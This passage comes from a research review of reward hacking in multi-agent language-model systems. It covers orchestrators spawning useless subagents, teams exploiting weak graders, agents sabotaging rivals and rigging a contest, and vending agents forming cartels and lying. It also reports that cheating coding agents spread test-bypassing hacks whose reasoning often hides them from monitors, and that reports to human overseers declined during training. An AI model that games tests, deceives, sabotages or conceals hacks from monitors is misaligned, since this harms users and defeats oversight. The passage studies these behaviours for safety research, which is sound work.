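| Creates ten useless subagents, two of which finish | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.60 |
| Creates ten subagents for trivial subtasks, all of which finish | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.60 |

With only the bonus, ten useless subagents earn more reward than four useful ones. Adding the finish rate reverses this. But the orchestrator can still increase its reward by inventing subtasks so easy that every subagent finishes, because the finish rate doesn't measure whether a subtask was worth doing. As a third countermeasure, the developers removed this incentive too by reducing λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, so by the end only the quality of the result counted. This works if the orchestrator has learned to delegate by then and can still unlearn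 any tricks it picked up.

The developers also limited each run by its critical steps, a measure of how long the work takes when subagents run side by side. At each stage, they add the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent).

Suppose a job takes one agent 40 steps. If the orchestrator spends one step dividing it into four equal parts, the job takes 1 + 10 = 11 critical steps. An uneven split, with one part of 25 steps and three of 5, takes 26. If the orchestrator makes the even split but also adds six useless subagents that run for three steps each, the total is still 11. The limit therefore rewards a good division of work but doesn't penalise waste, and the user still pays for the extra computation.

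The pointless subagents are a clearer case of reward hacking than the silent reasoning agent, because the designers explicitly rewarded creating subagents and the system earned that reward without dividing the work usefully. However, *Kimi K2.5* doesn't report how often this happened or how much it reduced the quality of the results. Training accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together. On searches that cover many sources, the finished system scored 79.0 on a measure of how accurately and completely it found the requested items, compared with 72.8 for a single agent, and it was up to 4.5 times as fast, so at least some of its subagents were doing useful work on these tasks.

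These figures come from the company that makes the product. Zhang calls Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator, but treats its reported scale as a claim that nobody has independently reproduced. The developers say the next version, K2.6, can use up to 300 subagents, so useless ones would waste more computation.

### Training nine agents on one reward

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained every agent in the team, an approach that Kimi's developers had avoided. An orchestrator, called the CEO, can hire up to eight specialists. All of them run on the same weights, share files and a message board, and can read one another's full records. Training applies a single advantage, based on the team's total reward, to everything the agents write, without estimating what each agent contributed.

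Over 200 training steps, the teams' average score on 16 benchmarks kept out of training rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent. A team of language models can therefore learn without individual credit. A team with individual credit might still have learned faster or wasted less effort, but Zarov and colleagues did not train one for comparison.

Their set-up also had several features that could counter the problems of a shared reward. Each update used 200 groups of 16 attempts at first and up to 900 groups later, so chance in any single attempt mattered less. The time limit for each attempt rose from two hours to just over five. Most tasks gave credit for partial progress, so a team could earn more by getting more done in parallel before time ran out. The mathematics problems in Zhang and colleagues' study offered no such advantage, because the meta-thinking agent could often solve the whole problem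 itself.

The reward wasn't entirely collective either. An agent that made a faulty tool call received a penalty for that turn. The whole team was also penalized if the orchestrator hired fewer specialists than its budget allowed. This team penalty addresses the same problem as Kimi's bonus for creating subagents and carries the same risk. If the penalty is 0.02 for each unfilled place, hiring a specialist with nothing to do raises the team's reward by 0.02. Zarov and colleagues describe no separate reward for finished subtasks and no plan to phase the penalty out.

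The researchers also had to stop whole teams from learning to do nothing. Some tasks, such as betting, can earn a negative reward. Suppose one team gains 10, another loses 30 and a third places no bets. The average is about −6.7, so the third team has an advantage of about +6.7, and training would make doing nothing more likely. In several such environments, the researchers left out attempts that earned zero reward. This removes the incentive for a whole team to do nothing, but it doesn't affect an idle specialist whose team earns a nonzero reward.

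### Were any of the specialists idle?

Zarov and colleagues do not report how often a specialist did nothing useful. Their measures of working time exclude waiting for messages, and their estimate of how long a task takes assumes that waiting adds no time. Those choices make sense for studying coordination and speed, but they leave out much of the information that would show whether a specialist was idle.

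Some of their other results bear on the question indirectly. The total number of turns grew roughly in proportion to N^0.80, where N is the number of specialists, not counting the orchestrator. Going from one specialist to eight therefore multiplied the turns by about 5.3, while the whole team, including the orchestrator, grew 4.5 times, from two agents to nine. On average, then, agents in larger teams were about as active as those in smaller ones, even though turns per specialist fell by a third.

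Lines of code grew much more slowly, in proportion to N^0.41, so eight specialists wrote only about 2.3 times as much as one. Many tasks had a fixed target that needed a limited amount of code, and specialists who test or review work may write little, so the slow growth doesn't show that specialists were shirking. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended tasks, compared with 0.31 on tasks with a fixed answer or specification.

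The division of work also became less equal. When the task was to build software from scratch, the share of opening plans that divided the program into parts for different agents fell from 71 to 36 per cent. Plans with one main builder, supported by testing and review, rose from 22 to 49 per cent. Lead engineers made twice as many calls to production tools as other specialists. A team could have a single dominant builder because the other agents are lazy, but also because they are doing useful checks.

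Some evidence suggests that these checks were real. The share of teams in which an agent reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 per cent, and some reviews found actual faults. In one case, a test engineer traced a failed test to a colleague's function and explained how to fix it. After the repair, the team passed 36 of 37 tests. In another, a reviewer's correction to a colleague's reading of a chemical structure was wrong. The number of reviews doesn't show how many were useful, and agents could learn to write reviews that look helpful but find nothing.

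The final scores suggest that the last few specialists often added little. The table shows the same trained model's results, in per cent, under different limits on hiring.

| Benchmark | No specialists | Up to two | Up to four | Up to eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 |
| IMO-ProofBench Advanced (mathematical proofs) | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 |
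| SWE-Bench Pro V2, hard set (programming) | 27.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work on a command line) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 |

Each increase in the maximum team size helped on JobBench, but on the other three benchmarks, teams of up to eight did worse than teams of up to four. The extra specialists may have been idle, got in the others' way or taken up time with messages. The programming benchmark has only 51 tasks, so one task changes its score by about 2 points.

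Much of the teams' advantage also came from using more computation. When Zarov and colleagues made a single agent write as much as an eight-specialist team before it could submit, the agent recovered about four fifths of the team's gain on the benchmarks where the team had done better. The team's main advantage was speed, since it reached similar scores in about a third of the estimated time.

The system already collects information that could answer the question more directly. When all the specialists are waiting, the orchestrator receives a count of the turns each has taken since its last check, which helps it tell whether a quiet specialist has been working. At the end of a task, it must also write an exit review of each remaining specialist, describing what the specialist delivered and giving it a score from 0 to 10. Zarov and colleagues publish neither the counts nor the scores. Because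 the scores come from another copy of the same model, a better test would also rerun some tasks without one specialist's contributions and check whether the result got worse.

### Whole teams that did too little

Some teams earned rewards without doing the task, whether or not any agent was idle. Zarov and colleagues repeatedly checked their training tasks and made 305 fixes. In 16 of their 147 training environments, a constant answer or something equally trivial could earn much of the score.

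In one task, teams had to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs. An interpreter that printed "error" for every program earned about three quarters of the best honest score, because "error" was the expected result for many of the test cases. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended with exactly that score. Some may have been honest attempts that failed on every program, but they earned the same reward as a deliberate trick.

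In another task, teams had to write a database server in the programming language Rust. One team submitted a small Rust program that started a server written in Python. Fifteen environments needed fixes for this kind of substitution. Crediting agents individually would not have prevented either shortcut, because the fault was in how the final result was scored. An agent that supplied the trick would have seemed to contribute a great deal.

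### Does a collective reward teach cooperation?

Zarov and colleagues also tested their model in games where players could choose whether to cooperate. In a public goods game, each player can keep its tokens or contribute to a pool that benefits everyone, which makes free-riding possible. Without punishment, players contributed an average of 49 per cent of their tokens after 50 training steps and 81 per cent after 100. The average then fell to 31 per cent after 150 steps and rose to 51 per cent by step 200.

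The result shows that training on a collective reward had not produced a stable habit of contributing. It isn't evidence that agents free-rode during their real work, because a player's own payoff in the game differed from the team's reward in training. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 per cent, which suggests that the model responded to the incentives in each game.

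A different game, the stag hunt, separated selfishness from doubt about others. Everyone does best if enough players choose the stag, but a player who chooses the hare gets a smaller, certain reward. The share choosing the stag fell from 98 to 56 per cent during training. In their written reasoning, the agents cited the safety of the certain reward more often but did not become more openly selfish. They failed to coordinate, which an observer who saw only their choices could mistake for free-riding.

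Training also changed what agents told people outside the team. In a simulated evaluation, other agents pressed the model to join a cyberattack that would help them score on an unsolvable task. It refused at every stage of training, but the share of runs in which an agent reported the plan to the human evaluators fell from 77 per cent at step 50 to zero by step 186. In a second scenario, which tested whether agents would take control from a human committee, reports also became rare and stayed rare. In a third, about an unsafe product, they fell and then returned to roughly their earlier level. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because nothing in training rewarded it, but they did not test this by training a model with such a reward.

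## When do agents pursue their own task at the expense of others?

An agent can also damage a team's work while doing its own part diligently. Agents in a workflow often share a token budget, a machine for running tests or a set of files, and an agent that takes as much as it can use may leave too little for the others. Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what its developers told it to pursue. Most of the evidence comes from games and simulations in which several language models compete, or choose between their own gain and the group's.

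### Five agents and one lake

Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever five agents leave in it doubles by the next month, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. They can take 10 tonnes each every month, because the 50 tonnes that remain grow back to 100. If each takes 12 instead, the 40 tonnes that remain grow only to 80. The same catch in the second month leaves 20 tonnes, which grow to 40, too few for a third catch of 60. If the agents take all 40, each has caught 32 tonnes in three months and there are no fish left. Agents that kept to 10 tonnes a month would have caught 30 each by then, but 40 each after the fourth month.

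Overfishing by every agent leaves them all worse off, but it is tempting because one agent can gain from it while the others hold back. If one takes 12 tonnes and the others take 10, the stock recovers only to 96. To bring it back to 100, the agents must catch 46 tonnes the next month instead of 50, which is 0.8 less for each if they split the reduction equally. The agent that took more has gained 2 tonnes and lost 0.8, while each of the others has lost 0.8 and gained nothing. Like a shirker in one of Holmstrom's teams, it keeps the whole gain and bears only part of the loss.

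*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) tests language models on problems of this kind in a simulation called GovSim. Five copies of one model share a resource, discuss how to use it and decide how much to take. Only the largest and most powerful models ever reached a sustainable outcome, and the best of them sustained the resource in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Communication between the agents was critical to sustaining it.

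Agents that deplete a shared stock may be selfish, or they may simply have failed to foresee the effect of their catch. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes GovSim's smaller models as depleting the resource "despite good intentions". To address the lack of foresight, one version of the simulation adds a warning to the prompt, quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), that the stock will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount. In the lake, that amount would be 10 tonnes when the stock is full and 8 when it is down to 80. Both an agent that lacked foresight and one that cares only about its own catch over the whole year could use this information, so fishing less after reading the warning isn't proof of concern for others.

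Researchers still use GovSim, for example in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), but the 54 per cent figure is for models from 2024. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a more recent case of overuse. Agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. To get their own jobs through, they quickly flooded the system with automatic requests, about 30 a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

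Anthropic also offers an explanation that doesn't require selfishness. Copies of one model in the same situation tend to choose the same action, so an action that does little harm when one agent takes it can overwhelm a shared system when they all do. In the lake, one overfisher reduces the next month's stock to 96 tonnes, while five that reason alike reduce it to 80. Anthropic saw the same pattern in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone loses if they all do. The agents could talk to each other, yet they all settled on one strategy and defected at the same time.

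### Keeping tokens out of the pool

In a public goods game, players add to a shared pool instead of taking from one. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, whatever each player had put in. If all seven share one pool, a player that contributes c tokens earns

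20 − c + 1.6 × (total contributions) / 7.

If all seven players contribute their 20 tokens, each earns 32. If one player keeps its tokens, it earns 20 + 1.6 × 120/7, or about 47.4, and the other six each earn about 27.4. Each token contributed adds 0.6 to the group's total wealth but returns only about 0.23 to the player that contributed it.

Before contributing, each player also chose between two groups with separate pools. One had no sanctions. In the other, members could spend tokens from an extra allowance of 20 to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1, and each token spent on punishment took 3 from the recipient. Including this allowance, each player earned 52 per round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody did. Players saw anonymised records of earlier rounds but could not send messages.

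The table gives the average contribution out of 20, the percentage of free riders (players contributing 5 tokens or fewer) and the average payoff per round.

| Model | Contribution | Free riders | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 29.5% | 37.0 |
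| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 39.8 |

The bottom five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. All five contributed less on average than the four ordinary models, and the two o1 models free-rode in more than half of cases. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation, and may impair it.

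The results for o3-mini make it doubtful that reasoning itself is the cause. It is the only model in the table tested at several reasoning levels, and its average contribution rose with each level. Free-riding disappeared at the medium level but became common at the high level, where most of the other players contributed nearly everything. The o1 models differ from GPT-4o and Llama in much more than how long they reason, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

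At the high level, o3-mini also earned less than the 40 tokens that players would have received if nobody had contributed or punished. This is probably because each token spent on punishment destroys 4 in total. A group with many generous contributors can therefore earn less than a group of free riders.

A copy of o1-mini that kept its tokens acted as if only its own payoff mattered, while copies of Llama acted as if the group's payoff mattered too. Because the prompts deliberately named no goal, the o1-mini copy wasn't disobeying its instructions or exploiting a badly chosen score. The models' tendencies may not last from one version to the next. In Zarov and colleagues' public goods game, the same model's contributions rose and fell sharply during training.

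### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Developers normally give their agents goals, but those goals can clash. Anthropic had seen agents come into conflict in real use, and built an experiment around it. Three copies of the same Claude model had to rewrite the same Python program, the backend of a web service, each in a different programming language. The program ran on a machine that all three could change, and none of them knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours for each model.

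All the models quickly assumed that the others were impeding them on purpose, and began to sabotage the others' work while protecting their own. Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes: force (one agent shut the others out), passivity (all but one gave up), a truce that all three agents accepted, and no settlement.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its episodes, or about 118 of 120. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or, in dozens of cases, remained unsettled.

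Agents can fight before they reach a truce, so a truce rate of 98 per cent does not mean that 98 per cent of episodes were peaceful. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and negotiated. Anthropic notes that its more capable models were not simply better behaved, because they could also take forceful action more quickly. The damage done before a truce would still matter to someone relying on the shared machine.

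A truce does not always give the users what they wanted, either. Many successful truces involved cleaning up harmful code, explaining the clash and asking a person to intervene. But in several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust, and it won. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions, although no user had agreed to a contest.

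The conflict had two causes that the experiment doesn't separate. The agents' instructions were incompatible, since the service could run only one version, and the agents also wrongly took one another for saboteurs. Many truces began when they realised that the others had different instructions. Anthropic could test how much this mistake mattered by telling the agents at the start that others might have conflicting instructions. If most of the sabotage then disappeared, giving agents better information would be a more promising remedy than changing their values.

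Anthropic compares such behaviour to taking a request for new shoes too literally. The request leaves out the size and budget, but a sensible buyer would still respect them. Similarly, someone who asks for a program in Rust presumably doesn't want the agent to sabotage colleagues to deliver it. The written instruction therefore resembles a proxy reward, because an agent can satisfy it in a way its author would reject. However, the experiment involved no score, so it can't show whether training had rewarded such single-mindedness.

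### Cartels among vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, runs a simulation in which fully obeying the instructions may require treating others badly. In the simulation, as described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. Its prompt instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance by the end of the year. In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email one another.

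According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. These actions harmed customers as well as competitors.

Sellers can form a cartel just to earn more, without wanting to harm anyone. Suppose two sellers buy an item for 10, and ten customers buy from whichever is cheaper. If both charge 14, each sells five items and earns 20. If one drops its price to 13, it sells all ten and earns 30, so the other has to respond. If they keep undercutting each other until both charge 11, each earns only 5. Compared with that outcome, an agreement to stay at 14 earns each seller 15 more and costs the customers 30 more in total.

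Agents in a separate Anthropic experiment reached such agreements readily. Three to eight sellers faced identical wholesale prices, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. More cooperation between agents therefore isn't always better for the people who depend on them.

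Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 traces some of the behaviour in Vending-Bench to training. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. The company found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out for Opus 4.8.

Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models, but accounts differ on how much. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the behaviours disappeared. Andon Labs, which ran the tests, found that the model still fixed prices, though less often, but no longer committed the other abuses the lab had previously reported.

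Opus 4.8 also made less money. Anthropic attributes this to the model being easier to scam and worse at negotiating, which suggests that the discarded training had taught useful skills along with the dishonesty. Andon Labs offers another explanation for part of the loss. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so its context window filled up sooner and the system had to condense its history more than twice as often. It did much better at a lower setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7. Some of the lost profit may therefore have come from the model forgetting things rather than from its being more honest.

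Similar conduct returned in later models, so the discarded training can't be the whole explanation. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing offer and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock. In an Arena round against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to initiate price collusion. It also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a Vending-Bench record while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds.

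Anthropic's models are not the only ones that behave this way. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an Arena round in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to Opus 5 and Kimi K3, and soon sold below it. The models came from different developers, but all had a prompt that put their own bank balance first, which may explain much of their similar behavior.

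### Obeying a competitive payoff

An agent that joins a cartel because its instructions put its bank balance above everything else is pursuing the goal it was given. The conduct may be dishonest, and illegal if a real business did it, but the agent isn't exploiting a gap between the score and the aim, because in the simulation the balance is both.

The same conduct would be reward hacking if a shop owner had used the bank balance as a proxy for a sound business. She would also want customers to return and the business to stay within the law, and an agent that kept customers' refunds would raise this year's balance while undermining those goals. Anthropic's training could have had a similar gap. The company wanted commercial skill and resistance to manipulation, but got a model that was also dishonest. If the training score favoured deals that the model won by lying, the model had learned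 to game the score, and its conduct in Vending-Bench would be carried over from training.

The cases differ in what the agents had to pursue, and so in whether "reward hacking" describes them.

| Case | Instructed aim | Who bears the harm | Gap between the score or instruction and the real aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovSim | Own consumption, and a resource that lasts | Every agent, including the one that takes too much | Not needed to explain a collapse, which defeats both aims |
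| Public goods game | None | The other players | Undefined, because there is no stated aim |
| Incompatible instructions | A program in one particular language | The other agents and their users | Likely, because the user would object to sabotage |
| Vending-Bench Arena | Own bank balance | Customers and rivals | None if profit is the aim, but present if the owner also wants honest trade |
| Yadav and colleagues' information game | The group's revenue | The whole group | Between the instructed aim and how o3 behaved, with no score that rewarded withholding |

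The last row comes closest to a cooperative workflow, because o3 had no competitive payoff to obey when it withheld information.

### From games to workflows

Agents in a workflow usually have roles, a common task and a way to talk to each other. The public goods players had none of these, and the vending agents had instructions to win. We therefore can't use a high rate of free-riding or collusion in such games to estimate how often a coder will damage a reviewer's work. Players in these games also know the payoffs of their choices, whereas a coder can only guess the value of leaving helpful notes for the next agent.

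Models may also treat a simulation as a game to win. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Opus 4.8 could reliably distinguish the institute's evaluations from real use when asked to. Those evaluations concerned sabotage of safety research, but a simulated year of running vending machines should be at least as easy to recognise. A model might behave more ruthlessly if it thinks no real customer can lose money, or more carefully if it suspects a test, so it isn't clear which way this biases the results.

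Anthropic also studied groups of 10 to 80 agents that spent 12 hours building one web-based text fantasy game. The agents worked on shared code through pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone has to merge into the main version. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few reached the main version. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

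Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files and hardly worked with the others. Only Sonnet 5 both merged a high share of its changes and had several agents write the same files. Every model's finished games were poor, with unplayable speeds and baffling controls.

Measured by merged changes, these teams improved greatly between model generations, but the finished game showed little improvement. Nobody rewarded the agents for merging, so this isn't reward hacking, and keeping to one's own files can be a sensible division of labour. Anthropic blames the poor games largely on the models' taste. But the experiment shows that each part of a project can look finished while the whole is hardly usable. If developers trained such a team using merged changes as the reward, the agents could easily score well by staying out of shared files.

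The games become more relevant when developers themselves introduce competition into a workflow. Anderson warns about training that rewards each agent according to how much it seems to have contributed compared with the others. He expects this to encourage agents to free-ride, claim credit they haven't earned and disguise their work so that others can't build on it. In automated research, for example, agents that can see one another's code changes might start to obscure their own. These predictions follow from how the agents are rewarded, but experiments have not yet confirmed them.

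Suppose two coders each complete 4 useful parts of a program, and each is rewarded with its share of the total, 0.5. The first could also write notes that would let the second complete 6. The team would then have 10 parts instead of 8, but the first coder's share would fall to 0.4, so it gets a larger reward by withholding the notes. A vending agent in Vending-Bench likewise earns more by deceiving a rival, but beating the rival is part of the aim there. The coders' developers want as many useful parts as possible and chose the competitive reward only to achieve that, so a coder that withholds its notes to protect its share is reward hacking.

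## How does one agent's shortcut spread to the others?

Agents in a workflow read one another's code, plans and notes, so one agent can pass a shortcut on to others that nobody rewarded for using it. In the bank-statement team, a new coder might find an old program that passed the final test without totalling anything correctly, and build its own program the same way. Hu and colleagues set out to measure how often coding agents do this.

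### Preparing an agent that cheats

To get agents that cheated reliably, the researchers first trained four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on about 47,000 invented documents. These described code that makes tests pass without solving the task, and called this misaligned behaviour. After some ordinary instruction training, the models practised on 1,461 hard programming problems and earned a reward for passing the tests.

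The agents were rewarded for passing the ordinary test, a lenient evaluator that an agent's own files can interfere with. Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a confirmed hack if it contained a known device, passed the lenient evaluator and failed the strict one. They read 400 of these submissions and judged all of them to be hacks. The two Qwen models also learned to write expected answers into their code, which the definition doesn't count as a confirmed hack.

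The reasoning that the models wrote before their code often did not reveal the hack. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, found that the reasoning hid or disguised about 30 per cent of the Qwen models' hacks and nearly all of those by Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. A person who labelled 150 hacks by one of the Qwen models put the figure at 24 per cent. Training did not reward concealment, but the models received part of their reward for including a block of reasoning, whatever it contained, and the judge counted generic filler as hiding. Someone monitoring the reasoning would therefore miss many hacks, though the models may not have meant to conceal them.

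In a separate experiment, the researchers described the devices in the prompt and added that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use them. The models still learned to use them, but later and slightly less often. Afterwards, a small Qwen model could still identify the devices as hacks when asked general questions about code, but when asked about its own code, it tended to describe them as a way of preventing hacks.

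Hu and colleagues chose two of the models trained on documents, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B, as the sources from which cheating might spread. Versions that had only the documents or only the programming practice, rather than both, passed on almost no cheating. Because the sources were specially trained, the experiments measure how a shortcut spreads once an agent has it, not how often agents pick one up in ordinary use. The spread doesn't depend on this training, since a Gemma without it spread hacks at similar rates when its prompt told it to cheat and to encourage others to do the same. The next agent seems to be influenced by the code it reads, regardless of how the first agent came to write it.

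### Examples, failed attempts, shared memory and plans

The researchers gave the sources' work to 14 unaltered models, from small open ones to leading commercial ones, on 163 new problems. In the simplest setup, they showed a model three, five or ten of a source's solutions, with a note that each had passed the automated grader. These solutions were to other problems, so the model could copy a method but not an answer. In another version, a model whose first attempt failed received the test output and could revise its code for up to eight rounds.

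The researchers also had the source and the other model work through 12 problems side by side, with a shared memory of past solutions and results. Finally, they had the source write a plan for the other model to turn into code. The table gives the percentage of confirmed hacks with Qwen2.5-Coder-14B as the source.

| Model | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples | 10 examples, after a failed attempt | Shared memory | Plan, one attempt |
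|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 73.6 | 84.9 | 17.9 | 28.7 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 73.0 | 76.5 | 80.6 | 14.0 | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1 | 15.7 | 17.4 | 44.4 | 11.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2 | 25.2 | 40.9 | 8.7 | 16.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 24.9 | 0.0 | not tested |

Opus 4.7 copied the shortcut from most sets of examples, and more often when it saw more examples, while GPT-5.5 hardly ever copied it. A low rate can mean that a model is unwilling to cheat, but also that it didn't recognise the shortcut or couldn't reproduce it. Llama-3.3-70B copied nothing from examples, yet it produced hacks for 16 per cent of problems when it worked from the source's plans. About 72 per cent of those plans called for a hack, and nearly all of these explicitly included the aim of getting past the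 tests. Llama could evidently write the code once a plan described it, so its failure to copy from examples is poor evidence that it is unwilling to cheat.

The form of the code mattered too. With ten examples from the Gemma source, Opus 4.7's rate was 18.6 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for the Qwen source. The Qwen source usually put its hack in a separate file that looked like reusable test code, whereas Gemma's was usually a bare command with no visible connection to the problem. The prompts didn't forbid such code, so some models may have mistaken the Qwen file for part of the team's normal set-up. An agent that made this mistake would spread the hack without intending to cheat.

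GPT-5.5's hacking rate rose from 0.4 to 24.9 per cent once it had failed and received the test output. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second leaves out every problem that the model passed at its first attempt. If it passed 90 of 100 problems the first time and then hacked a quarter of the other ten, that would add only 2.5 hacks. The same selection probably explains why Opus 4.7's rate appears to fall from 84.9 to 17.9 per cent. Most of its hacks had already passed, leaving at most about 25 of the 163 problems for the second figure. Even so, a safety test that recorded only first attempts would have missed nearly all of GPT-5.5's hacks.

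### When does a shortcut outlive its source?

Hu and colleagues built chains of six agents running on the same model to test whether hacks survive after the source leaves. The first agent saw the source's passing work, and each later agent saw only the passing work of the one before it. On the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks along the chain. On problems the model could solve by itself at most half the time, hacks persisted in several chains and could become more common with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

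A formula from the paper helps to explain the difference:

R = kθ/u.

Each agent sees k examples. It produces a hack with probability θ if exactly one of them is a hack, and it passes the lenient evaluator with probability u if none of them are. When the share of hacks is small, it changes by a factor of R from one agent to the next.

Suppose 2 per cent of the passing programs are hacks and each agent sees five of them. About 10 per cent of agents' attempts then include one hacked example. If θ is 0.06, about 0.6 per cent of attempts produce a new hack. On easy problems, where u is 0.6, these hacks make up about 1 per cent of the programs that pass, so R is 0.5 and the share halves. On hard problems, where u is 0.2, they make up about 3 per cent, so R is 1.5. After three agents, the original 2 per cent falls to about 0.25 per cent on the easy problems and grows to nearly 7 per cent on the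 hard ones. The share grows on hard problems because the next agent has less honest work to see, even though the agents are no more willing to cheat on them.

The formula assumes that agents see randomly chosen examples, never cheat without having seen a hack, and respond the same way along the chain. It also applies only while hacks are rare. A shortcut can therefore persist even when R is below 1 if it starts out common, as it may when the first agent has learned to cheat.

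Agents' responses changed because the code changed. Later agents in Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains surrounded the trick with normal-looking code and added comments justifying it, which a judge model rated as increasingly persuasive. On hard problems, Hu and colleagues estimated R at 3.4 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) for hacks with such comments and below 1 for hacks without them.

The sixth agent's code also spread more easily to other models. Given ten examples of it, Qwen3-235B produced hacks in 87.1 per cent of its submissions, compared with 15.6 per cent when the examples came from the original Gemma source. The comments may not be the only reason, since Gemini's code probably looked more competent in other ways.

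Hu and colleagues also mixed correct solutions into what Gemini's agents passed on, to test whether honest work dilutes hacks. Their formula predicted that hacks would stop growing once correct solutions made up about 53 per cent of the candidates. Hacks multiplied when the researchers added no correct solutions, persisted at 36 per cent, and declined at 53 and 69 per cent. The results fit the prediction fairly well, but they come from three chains per condition, and the researchers estimated θ from hacks produced by the same kind of chain.

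### Who gets the work, and whose answer survives

A cheating agent can affect a team even if no other agent copies it. In one experiment, an orchestrator assigned each problem to one of four coders, including a cheating agent called the source agent. The orchestrator could read the coders' earlier programs and see how often each coder had passed the lenient evaluator. Several orchestrators chose the source agent more often than they chose an ordinary version of the same model when it took the source agent's place. Some did so even without information about the coders' size or cost.

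Suppose the cheating coder solves three problems in ten but passes nine, while an honest coder solves six and passes the same six. An orchestrator that judges by passes will give the cheating coder more work. The orchestrator is trying to get problems solved but is relying on a misleading record, so it isn't gaming a reward itself. If the team shares its code, the cheating coder's extra work also gives the other agents more hacks to copy.

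In another experiment, three ordinary coders and a source each attempted the same problem, and another model wrote the team's final answer from their four programs and test results. When at least one ordinary coder had passed, fewer than 1 per cent of final answers were hacks, whichever model wrote them. When only the source had passed, Opus 4.7 delivered a hack in 23.1 per cent of cases with the Qwen source and 42.7 per cent with the Gemma source. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 34.5 and 12.8 per cent of cases respectively, and most other models delivered few or no hacks. The team may have had no correct program in these cases, so the harm is in telling the user that a failed job succeeded.

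### Copying a cheat that the rules forbid

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested released models with no special training and told every agent not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs. Each problem in the main experiments had a faulty test that no correct program could pass. An agent could cheat against its instructions, submit honest code that failed, or stop and report the fault.

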